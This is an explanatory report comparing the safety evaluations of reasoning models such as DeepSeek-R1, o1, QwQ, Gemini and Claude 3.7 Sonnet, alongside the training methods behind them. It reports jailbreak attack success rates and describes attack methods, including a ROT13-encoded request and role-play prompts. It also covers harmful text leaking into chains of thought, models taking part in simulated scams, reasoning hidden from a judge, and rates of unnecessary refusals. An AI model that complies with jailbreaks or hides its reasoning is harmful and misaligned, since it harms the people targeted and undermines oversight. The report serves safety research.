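DeepSeek's HarmBench results show how much the chain of thought can matter. The company combined HarmBench with five other public benchmarks: Simple Safety Tests (SST), a set of plainly dangerous requests; BBQ, which measures social bias; Anthropic Red Team (ART), a collection of prompts that people wrote to attack an earlier model; XSTest; and Do-Not-Answer (DNA), a set of questions that a model should decline. Higher scores are safer, and the figures in brackets are without DeepSeek's filter:

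| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | V3 | R1, chain of thought hidden | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| BBQ | 92.1 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| ART | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| XSTest | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| DNA | 95.9 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
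| HarmBench | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 83.0 | 96.0 (67.0) | 96.3 (58.0) | 89.3 (35.0) |
| Average | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 96.3 (91.5) | 96.0 (89.7) | 95.0 (85.9) |

R1 looks safer on the averages than on HarmBench alone. Nearly every model scored above 90 on the other five benchmarks, so those scores barely distinguish the models. The unfiltered averages also change only the HarmBench score and reuse the other five.

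On HarmBench without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 when the grader saw the chain of thought and 58.0 when it did not. So for about 23% of the requests, R1 seems to have written harmful text in its chain of thought but given an acceptable final answer. Whether these are failures depends on what the user can see. An attacker could read R1's chain of thought but not o1's, so harmful text in o1's chain of thought would not have counted as a failure.

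Counting only final answers, instead of including the chain of thought, narrows the gap between R1 and V3 from 32 points to 9.

DeepSeek attributed much of the remaining shortfall to copyright. R1 often failed to refuse requests to reproduce protected text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Many readers would consider this less serious than helping with a weapon, but HarmBench weights both equally. Copyright cannot explain most of R1's low score, though, if DeepSeek kept HarmBench's usual mix. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the text requests, so failing all of them would account for only 25 of the 65 points R1 lost.

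DeepSeek's HarmBench scores are also hard to compare with anyone else's. The company judged HarmBench's standard grader unreliable and used GPT-4o instead. It described no attacks for this test, and its one example is a request with no jailbreak added, so R1's 35.0 is not comparable with Cisco's 100%.

### What outside researchers found

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of R1's reasoning, avoided the copyright problem by using 200 HarmBench requests from six other categories. Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to detect unsafe text, graded the responses. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the bare requests, V3 to 18.0%, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B to 13.5%, and Google's Gemma-2-9B to 0.5%.

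Requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs accounted for half of the difference between R1 and V3. R1 gave harmful responses to 46.4% of these requests (13 responses) and V3 to 3.6% (one response). Both models did badly on misinformation, at 58.8% for R1 and 50.0% for V3, and both refused nearly all requests for harassment.

The researchers then asked R1 to write jailbreaks, giving it four examples from JailbreakBench to imitate, and tried the results on all four models:

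| Model | Bare requests | With R1's jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |

Gemma had refused almost everything, but under attack it did no better than R1. This suggests that R1's failure rate under attack was not unusual for an open model of the time.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared R1 with o3-mini, V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. On 810 jailbreak prompts from a public set called WildGuard, with GPT-4o as grader, the attack success rates were:

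| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% |
| Llama fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% |

R1 was the most robust of the four open models. o3-mini did better, but more than half of the attacks succeeded even against it.

The gap between R1 and o3-mini was much larger on some tests that used no jailbreak. When Zhou and colleagues asked for help with 377 kinds of cyberattack, R1 responded safely 7.4% of the time and o3-mini 80.9%. When they told the models to trick a simulated victim into revealing information or running malicious software, R1 took part in all 200 conversations and o3-mini in 5% of them. The gap was smaller on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, where R1 responded safely 51.6% of the time and o3-mini 70.1%.

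Zhou and colleagues also read R1's chains of thought to find out how jailbreaks succeeded. Some never addressed whether the request was dangerous. Others raised the danger but were misled by how the request was disguised, or identified the danger and then followed the user's instructions anyway. When the chain of thought concluded that a request was unsafe, R1 refused in its final answer.

The chains of thought were less safe than the final answers on all four tests where Zhou and colleagues compared them. In tests of whether the model would run malicious code, for example, 49.6% of R1's answers were safe, but only 38.9% of its chains of thought were. This agrees with DeepSeek's HarmBench results. In some cases R1 described how to carry out an attack, then stated that it should not help and refused, but the description was still visible.

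R1's unsafe responses were also more useful to an attacker than V3's, a difference that attack success rates don't measure. Zhou and colleagues used two models trained to rate helpfulness to compare responses to the AIR-Bench prompts on which both R1 and V3 had failed. R1's responses scored higher because they were more detailed and better organised.

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) reported in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* that R1 gave unsafe responses to 12% of their prompts, compared with 1.2% for o3-mini, but they did not test the full R1. Their computers could not run the 671-billion-parameter model, so they used the 70-billion-parameter distilled version, the same fine-tuned Llama that Zhou and colleagues tested. Distillation can weaken the safety training of the model being fine-tuned, and the full and distilled versions of R1 scored quite differently on some of Zhou and colleagues'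 tests.

Arrieta and colleagues used their own tool to generate 1,260 prompts, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion methods. Many of the prompts referred to news from November 2024. GPT-3.5 graded the responses, and the researchers reviewed those it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from the distilled model and 15 from an early test version of o3-mini. They did not check the responses GPT-3.5 marked as safe, so the true numbers may be higher.

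OpenAI's filters had a large effect on this comparison too. They blocked 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. Of the 695 that got through, 2.2% drew an unsafe response. That is still far below 12%, but the filters had probably removed the most blatant requests. The results don't show how o3-mini would have responded to the blocked prompts, whereas the distilled model received all 1,260 without such a filter.

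### Where the studies agree

OpenAI's reasoning models did better than R1 or its distilled version in all four studies that included both. On jailbreaks, the difference was 74 points in the tests by Cisco and DeepSeek but only 17 in Zhou and colleagues' test. None of the studies could separate the effect of OpenAI's filters from the effect of its training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the hidden safety mechanisms of closed models limited their comparison.

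The studies disagree about whether R1 was easier to jailbreak than V3. One more study bears on this question. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese security standard for generative AI and tested both models in Chinese and English, with and without jailbreaks. These are the percentages of unsafe responses in the studies that included both models:

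| Study | R1, plain | V3, plain | R1, jailbreak | V3, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in-house questions | 25.2 | 17.6 | 85.9 | 36.4 |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 30.0 | 18.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues (AIR-Bench and WildGuard) | 48.4 | 61.2 | 73.9 | 84.6 |
| Ying and colleagues, in English | 54–69 | 9–21 | typically 85–95 | mostly 95–100 |

R1 was less safe than V3 on plain requests in three of the four studies. With jailbreaks, the studies split evenly. The difference in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* is 13 requests out of 200 and could be due to chance, so DeepSeek's own test is the only strong evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than V3.

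R1's jailbreak scores are fairly consistent across the four studies, at roughly 73% to 95%. V3's vary much more, and its rate in DeepSeek's test is unusually low. That may be because V3's training covered attacks similar to DeepSeek's templates. DeepSeek may also have graded R1's chain of thought together with its answers, which would raise R1's rate but not V3's. It did this by default on HarmBench but did not say whether it did so in the jailbreak test.

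Ying and colleagues attributed R1's higher rate on plain requests to its visible chain of thought. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because R1 and V3 also differ in how DeepSeek trained them. Ying and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that jailbreaks succeeded less often on R1 than on V3. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found the same for later versions, with attack success rates of 39.6% for R1 and 66.7% for V3.

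## How did QwQ, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini's thinking models score?

QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking responded safely to most plainly worded harmful requests, but QwQ gave unsafe responses to 36% of jailbreak prompts and Gemini to 47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every attack in an independent test, though that test had only 37 jailbreak prompts, many of them well known. These results come from different studies, so they cannot show which of the three families was hardest to jailbreak.

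### How SafeChain tested 12 reasoning models

The QwQ and Gemini scores come from *SafeChain*, in which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on two of the older benchmarks. They left out OpenAI's models because they wanted to grade the chain of thought, which OpenAI hides.

They used 310 StrongREJECT requests and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. They don't describe adding any attacks to the StrongREJECT requests, so only the WildJailbreak prompts tested resistance to jailbreaks. This means their StrongREJECT scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count only the most effective attacks.

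To choose a grader, Jiang and colleagues labelled 360 responses by hand and dropped 88 that they could not clearly call safe or unsafe. On the rest, Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for HarmBench's grader and 70.2% for phrase-matching. Llama Guard's accuracy on all responses is probably lower, because the dropped responses were hard to classify.

Llama Guard then judged each chain of thought together with its answer, so harmful text in either counted as a failure.

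In the main test, each model gave one response per prompt at temperature 0. In a second test, each model gave five responses per prompt with some randomness switched on, using 60 of the StrongREJECT requests and 50 of the WildJailbreak prompts. These are the percentages of safe responses in the main test, and of prompts that drew five safe responses in the second:

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT, all five safe | WildJailbreak, all five safe |
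|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 97.1 | 64.0 | 93.3 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 (Google) | 89.5 | 53.2 | 76.7 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 56.0 |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 76.4 | 46.4 | 41.7 | 24.0 |
| Skywork-o1 8B (Skywork) | 66.1 | 53.6 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 55.3 | 67.2 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| Sky-T1 32B (NovaSky) | 51.4 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
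| R1 distilled, 32B | 50.5 | 57.2 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 46.6 | 48.8 | 18.3 | 34.0 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 42.8 | 54.8 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 | 11.7 | 36.0 |

No model did well on both benchmarks. In the main test, each WildJailbreak score is based on 250 jailbreak prompts and has a margin of error of about six points, so QwQ, R1 and the 70B distilled model are too close to rank. Gemini scored far enough below QwQ that the gap is probably not due to chance. Jiang and colleagues warned that filters outside the model could have raised the scores of Gemini and Kimi, so Gemini might have scored even lower without them.

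R1 gave unsafe responses to 37% of the jailbreak prompts in this study, far below the 73% to 95% in the four studies that compared it with DeepSeek-V3. Either these attacks were weaker or the grader was more lenient. QwQ and Gemini might also have done much worse in those four studies.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that safety improves with size within the R1 family, but the evidence for this is weak. The six smaller models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so they differ from R1 in more than size. The 70B model also scored slightly higher than R1 on WildJailbreak in the main test.

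### QwQ

Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 as an experimental research model. The Qwen team's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, contains no safety test results. It lists safety among the model's limitations, says the model "requires enhanced safety measures" and advises caution in deploying it. The only other reference to safety is in the sample code, where the system prompt tells the model to be helpful and harmless.

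After that warning, QwQ's 97.1% on plain requests, the best score in the study, is surprising. NovaSky built Sky-T1 from the same chat model as QwQ, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, yet Sky-T1 scored only 51.4%. Much of the difference must therefore come from what each developer did afterwards, and Alibaba did not describe its work in the card.

QwQ's safety advantage over Sky-T1 shrank from 46 points on plain requests to 14 on jailbreaks. QwQ also did worse under repeated attempts. When Jiang and colleagues sent each jailbreak prompt five times, it gave at least one unsafe response to 54% of the prompts.

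The March 2025 release, QwQ-32B, is a different model. Alibaba trained it from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had no chat training, and disclosed slightly more about the process. According to *Compact Reasoning*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, the reinforcement learning had two stages, first rewarding correct maths answers and working code, then rewarding following instructions, using tools and matching human preferences.

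Alibaba (2025) wrote in its announcement that a general reward model had improved the model's "alignment with human preferences". This could include refusing harmful requests, but Alibaba did not say so. Neither the announcement nor the new model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, reports a safety test. Jiang and colleagues tested only the preview, so the March release has no score comparable to those in the table.

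### Gemini's thinking models

Google first released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*). The version in SafeChain is the second, which Epoch AI dates to 21 January 2025 in *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)*.

Google does not appear to have published a separate model card for Flash Thinking. The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (15 April 2025) covers the ordinary model, which lacked the thinking mode. SafeChain's scores are therefore the main evidence on how Flash Thinking handled harmful requests.

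Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025, also without a model card at first. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, criticised the card for omitting key results, such as those from testers who try to trick the model into giving dangerous help.

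In the version of the card updated on 9 May, Google listed its safety methods in general terms, including filtering the training data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback, and filters outside the model. Google gave its automated safety results only as changes from an older chat model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations in text conversations were 7.0 percentage points lower for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.6 points lower for the May version. Google did not give the older model's rate, so readers cannot work out how often either version broke the rules.

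Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), found that violation rates for 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash tended to be slightly higher when the chain of thought was visible. The studies of R1 found an effect in the same direction, but Google described a much smaller one.

An outside score for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced it as a standard set of five tests: HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests, BBQ, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduced these scores from the leaderboard in November 2025, with 1 as the best possible:

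| Model | HarmBench | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than R1 on HarmBench but no better than Llama 4 Maverick, a chat model. This weak result is hard to see in its average of 0.91, because it scored at least 0.96 on each of the other four tests.

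HELM's HarmBench score doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because HELM sends the requests from Mazeika and colleagues without adding a jailbreak. It also uses its own grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful responses to many of these plain requests, which is a more basic failure than being jailbroken.

The Future of Life Institute's table has no row for Flash Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or either version of QwQ. It marks Alibaba's later Qwen3-Max as not evaluated.

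### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic disclosed more than Alibaba or Google did. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes reinforcement learning guided by a written list of principles, which the company calls Constitutional AI. Anthropic also tried to reduce this model's unnecessary refusals. It generated several responses to each of a set of prompts of varying harmfulness, then paired the responses to train a preference model, which learns to judge which of two responses is better. If either response broke Anthropic's rules, Anthropic preferred the one that violated them less. If neither did, it preferred the more helpful one.

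Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but was slightly less safe. On internal prompts that Anthropic had kept out of training, with extended thinking off, unnecessary refusals fell by 45%, from 22.8% to 12.5%, and violations rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. With extended thinking on, unnecessary refusals fell by 31%.

Anthropic ran its jailbreak tests with extended thinking both on and off. The tests included jailbreak techniques from earlier rounds of testing, prompts in other languages, and long conversations that moved gradually from harmless requests to harmful ones. Anthropic reported that harmful final answers were about equally likely in the two modes, but it published no rates.

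It also found harmful content less often in Claude's chains of thought than in its final answers. Both DeepSeek and Zhou et al. found the reverse for R1. Anthropic still prepared for some harmful reasoning, with a classifier that checks the chain of thought as Claude writes it and encrypts anything that looks harmful so that the user cannot read it. Anthropic was also cautious about showing the chain of thought because anecdotal evidence suggested that it helps users work out how to jailbreak the model.

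Holistic AI, a British company that sells software for auditing AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, reported the results on 6 March. The audit used 37 jailbreak prompts and 200 other prompts on sensitive topics:

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Unsafe responses, all 237 prompts |
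|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 37 | 0 |
| o1 | 37 of 37 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 37 | 27 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 1 of 37 | not tested |

The gap between Claude and R1 is too large to be chance, but the test is weak evidence of how they would handle stronger attacks. The jailbreaks included "Do Anything Now" and similar role-play prompts that had circulated for years. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 had also refused every role-play attack, but not every attack of other kinds. Even against attacks of the same kind, Claude could have a true failure rate of nearly 10% and still resist all 37.

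Lazzaro reported that R1 responded unsafely to 11% of the 200 non-jailbreak prompts, but Holistic AI's figure is 27 unsafe responses across all 237 prompts. If those 27 include the 25 successful jailbreaks, R1 gave only two unsafe responses to the other 200 prompts, fewer than o1's five.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, giving unsafe responses to 26.2% of the prompts. DeepSeek's paper names only R1 and o1 as reasoning models, which suggests that it ran Claude with extended thinking off. The two tests used different attacks and graders, so the difference between 0% and 26.2% is not evidence that thinking protected Claude. Of the three tests, only Anthropic's varied the thinking mode, and it found no such benefit.

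Jiang and colleagues did not test Claude, so it has no SafeChain score to set beside those of QwQ and Gemini.

### Turning the thinking off, down or up

Jiang and colleagues did vary the amount of thinking, but only for the six distilled R1 models. They used three methods:

- No thinking: they gave the model an empty chain of thought, so that it had to answer at once.
- Short thinking: they supplied a brief chain of thought saying that the model could answer without much thought.
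- Long thinking: each time the model tried to stop, they made it continue, until they had done this ten times or the chain of thought had reached 10,000 tokens.

These are the percentages of safe responses for three of the models:

| Model and test | No thinking | Short | Normal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, StrongREJECT | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| 32B, StrongREJECT | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
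| 70B, StrongREJECT | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

All three changes made the models safer, and removing the thinking helped most. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the models had a safety "instinct" that a long chain of thought could override, while an even longer one let them reconsider. On jailbreaks, though, extra thinking improved safety only slightly.

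Part of the benefit of no thinking comes from the grading, since an empty chain of thought cannot contain harmful text. To see how large this effect might be, one can use another of their experiments, in which Llama Guard graded the chains of thought and the answers of R1 and its distilled versions separately:

| Chain of thought | Answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
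| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

When only the answers were counted, 63.5% of the StrongREJECT responses and 57.1% of the WildJailbreak responses were safe. Both figures are far below the models' scores with no thinking, so grading cannot explain the whole improvement.

The same table helps to explain why most of the distilled models scored as safer on jailbreaks than on plain requests in the main results. Responses to jailbreaks look safer when the chain of thought is counted (49.0% against 41.1% for plain requests), but less safe when only the answers are. A safe chain of thought also led to an unsafe answer more often on jailbreaks, about 12% of the time against 4% on plain requests.

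Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the models still answered harmless questions with thinking switched off, so some of the near-perfect scores may come from models refusing indiscriminately. Switching off thinking also removes a reasoning model's main advantage.

### The SafeChain training data

Jiang and colleagues wanted to make reasoning models safer without that loss. They first checked how fine-tuning on long chains of thought had changed Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model DeepSeek had started from, by comparing it with the 70B distilled model. GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of responses and preferred Llama's on safety in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled model's in 32.3%, which suggests that the fine-tuning had weakened Llama's safety. On jailbreaks alone, however, Zhou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded slightly less often on the distilled model than on Llama.

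To build the SafeChain dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak's training data and had the 70B distilled model respond to each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, each with a chain of thought. For comparison, they made a second dataset with the same prompts but with direct answers from GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned two of the distilled models on each dataset and tested them on safety, maths (MATH-500) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

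| Model | Training data | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None added | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| 7B | GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B | None added | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| 8B | GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |

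Training on SafeChain preserved the models' programming ability and most of their mathematical ability, but both models still gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the jailbreak prompts. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers improved safety much more but cut the models' LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. Those answers contained no long chain of thought, so they may have taught the models to skip their reasoning, with much the same effect as switching it off.

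Even SafeChain's modest gains on WildJailbreak may be overstated. The training and test prompts came from the same source, and Llama Guard both selected the training examples and graded the results.

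## How did the safety training of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 differ?

OpenAI taught o1 the text of its safety rules, trained it on examples of reasoning about them, and then rewarded answers that followed them. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for safe responses, but only in the last 400 steps of training, and it described no examples that taught R1 to reason about safety rules. These differences are consistent with the gap between the two models' jailbreak scores. The companies' accounts don't show which difference caused the gap, because their training methods differed in many ways and OpenAI did not disclose how much safety training o1 received.

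### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI blamed the failures of earlier safety training partly on two features of chat models. A chat model has to respond at once, without reasoning through a complicated or borderline request. It also has to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples without being shown them, so it may misjudge a request unlike any of the examples. This second problem is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

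Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's attempt to fix both problems. It depends on a safety specification, which is a written policy on what the model should refuse, allow or answer with care. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data at all. The result is a capable model that will go along with dangerous requests.
2. It takes prompts sorted into safety categories, such as extremism or violence, and puts the specification for the relevant category into the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). The helpful model then responds. Because it has the rules in front of it, its chain of thought refers to them.
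3. A second model acts as a judge. It also has the specification, and OpenAI uses its scores to keep only the best responses.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the user's message, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. It then applies reinforcement learning. The same judge, still with access to the specification, scores the model's answers, and these scores become part of the reward.

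The fourth step is unusual because the model must learn to cite a policy it can no longer see, which requires learning the policy's content. Researchers call this context distillation. They generate responses with some text in the prompt, then train the model to respond the same way without it. After training, o1 can recall the relevant rules during an ordinary conversation, so OpenAI does not have to put the policy into every prompt.

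In step 4, OpenAI trains the model on the reasoning as well as the answer. In step 5, it rewards only the answer and hides the chain of thought from the judge. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, explains in its guide to the method that this is because if the judge penalised bad reasoning, the model could learn to keep that reasoning out of its chain of thought and still act on it.

No person writes or labels the training responses. OpenAI considers this an advantage because fewer people are qualified to label responses as models become more capable. It would rather use human experts to evaluate the finished model. OpenAI makes this argument in the paper's introduction, which the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3* reprints with a translation.

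BlueDot points out that a mistake in the initial set-up could grow during training with nobody there to catch it. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog post from early 2025, argues that the apparent circularity of using a model's judgement to train its judgement is less of a concern, because a model able to pass college-level maths tests can certainly understand a list of rules. The hard part is getting the model to act on them, which is the purpose of the training.

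### o1's response to a request in cipher

OpenAI illustrated the method with extracts from one of o1's chains of thought. A user had asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user wrote the question in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and added instructions in plain text telling o1 to complete the request without printing the decoded message.

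o1 decoded the question letter by letter and then turned to OpenAI's policy. It reasoned that running such a website might be legal, but that wanting to hide from the police suggested something illegal. It classed the question as a request for help with wrongdoing. Next it considered the instruction to complete the request and concluded that obeying would mean giving prohibited help. It also concluded that the user had probably encoded the question to get around the policy. Its answer was a one-sentence refusal.

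This prompt combines the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described in chat models. The cipher puts the request in a form that ordinary safety training doesn't cover, and the harmless-looking instructions create a conflict between obedience and safety. o1 decoded the question into plain English, where the policy clearly applied. It classified the decoded question as against the rules before it labelled the message a trick, so it might well have refused even without detecting the jailbreak.

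The one example OpenAI chose shows that o1 can decode a disguised request and refuse it, but not how often it does so, and ROT13 is among the simplest ciphers. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), a study from outside OpenAI, found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, especially to requests encoded as mathematics. Evidently, o1 did not always refuse a disguised request that it could read.

### What OpenAI's own experiments found

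OpenAI ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to find out what that part contributed. It compared four versions of its training: with safety data in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, and in neither.

It concluded that the fine-tuning gives the model a "strong prior" for safe reasoning, meaning a tendency to reason about the rules from the start, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning.

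OpenAI also tested whether o1's safety training carried over to encodings and languages absent from the safety data. This is a direct test of mismatched generalisation, because the model had learned to read those encodings and languages from other data. OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment generalised strongly to unfamiliar cases like these.

That result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the rules well enough to apply them in any form. Or it may translate an unfamiliar request into English in its chain of thought, as it did with the cipher, and then handle it like any other English request. If the second explanation is right, reasoning matters more and the text of the specification matters less, so a reasoning model with more conventional safety training might generalise almost as well.

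OpenAI's ablations can't separate the effect of teaching the model the rules from the effect of showing it how to reason about them. The fine-tuning data does both, and the ablations remove all the safety data from a stage at once.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote the specification, generated the training data, supplied the judge and ran the tests. Nobody outside the company can repeat the ablations, because the models' weights are closed.

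The chain of thought also may not fully reflect the real cause of a refusal. OpenAI hopes that its method trains models to be "right for the right reasons". Astral Codex Ten compares the chain of thought to a graded homework reflection, in which pupils describe the diligent research their teacher wants to see instead of the quick search they did. The post notes that OpenAI reduced this danger by selecting chains of thought only during fine-tuning. It also argues that current models need their chains of thought, since they reason worse without them. BlueDot is more cautious and warns that OpenAI may not be reinforcing the behaviour it wants if the written reasoning isn't how the model reached its answer.

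### Is it just Constitutional AI?

Several commentators thought deliberative alignment largely repeated Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Both methods start from a written list of principles and use a model to judge responses against it. Astral Codex Ten summarized deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

In its original announcement, OpenAI distinguished deliberative alignment from Constitutional AI by how each method uses its principles. By OpenAI's account, Constitutional AI uses the principles only to produce labels, such as a judgement that one response is better than another. The model is trained on the labels but not on the principles themselves, so it doesn't learn anything in the principles that the labels leave out. In deliberative alignment, the training examples include the content of the principles and show how to apply them.

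OpenAI also argued that models trained with Constitutional AI do not reason before they answer. It contrasted its method with Self-Refine, in which a model improves its answers while responding but follows a fixed procedure and has never learned the specification.

The argument about reasoning was true of the chat models that Anthropic had released by December 2024, but it was more about those models than about Constitutional AI. It was out of date two months later, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which combined Constitutional AI with reasoning. OpenAI's method is still distinctive in teaching the rules themselves and giving examples of reasoning about them.

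The distinction OpenAI draws is real but modest. Astral Codex Ten calls o1's safety training method a good, straightforward extension of existing technology. Its originality has little bearing on why o1 resisted jailbreaks. But the distinction is useful for understanding DeepSeek, whose safety training for R1 relied on labels.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base rather than from its finished chat model, DeepSeek-V3. V3-Base had been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant, so R1 did not directly inherit V3's safety training.

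According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base into an experimental model called R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. The reward came from fixed rules. One checked whether the final answer was correct, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. Another checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. The two had equal weight, and neither concerned safety.

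For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each response with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each unsuccessful one has an advantage of about −0.6.

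R1-Zero became very good at mathematics. On AIME, an American competition for secondary school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand chains of thought that were easier to follow. Many were R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a conversational style.
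2. It applied reinforcement learning with the same kind of rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate correct solutions, combined them with other material, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the new collection of about 800,000 examples.
4. It applied reinforcement learning for another 1,700 steps. This was the only stage with a reward for safety.

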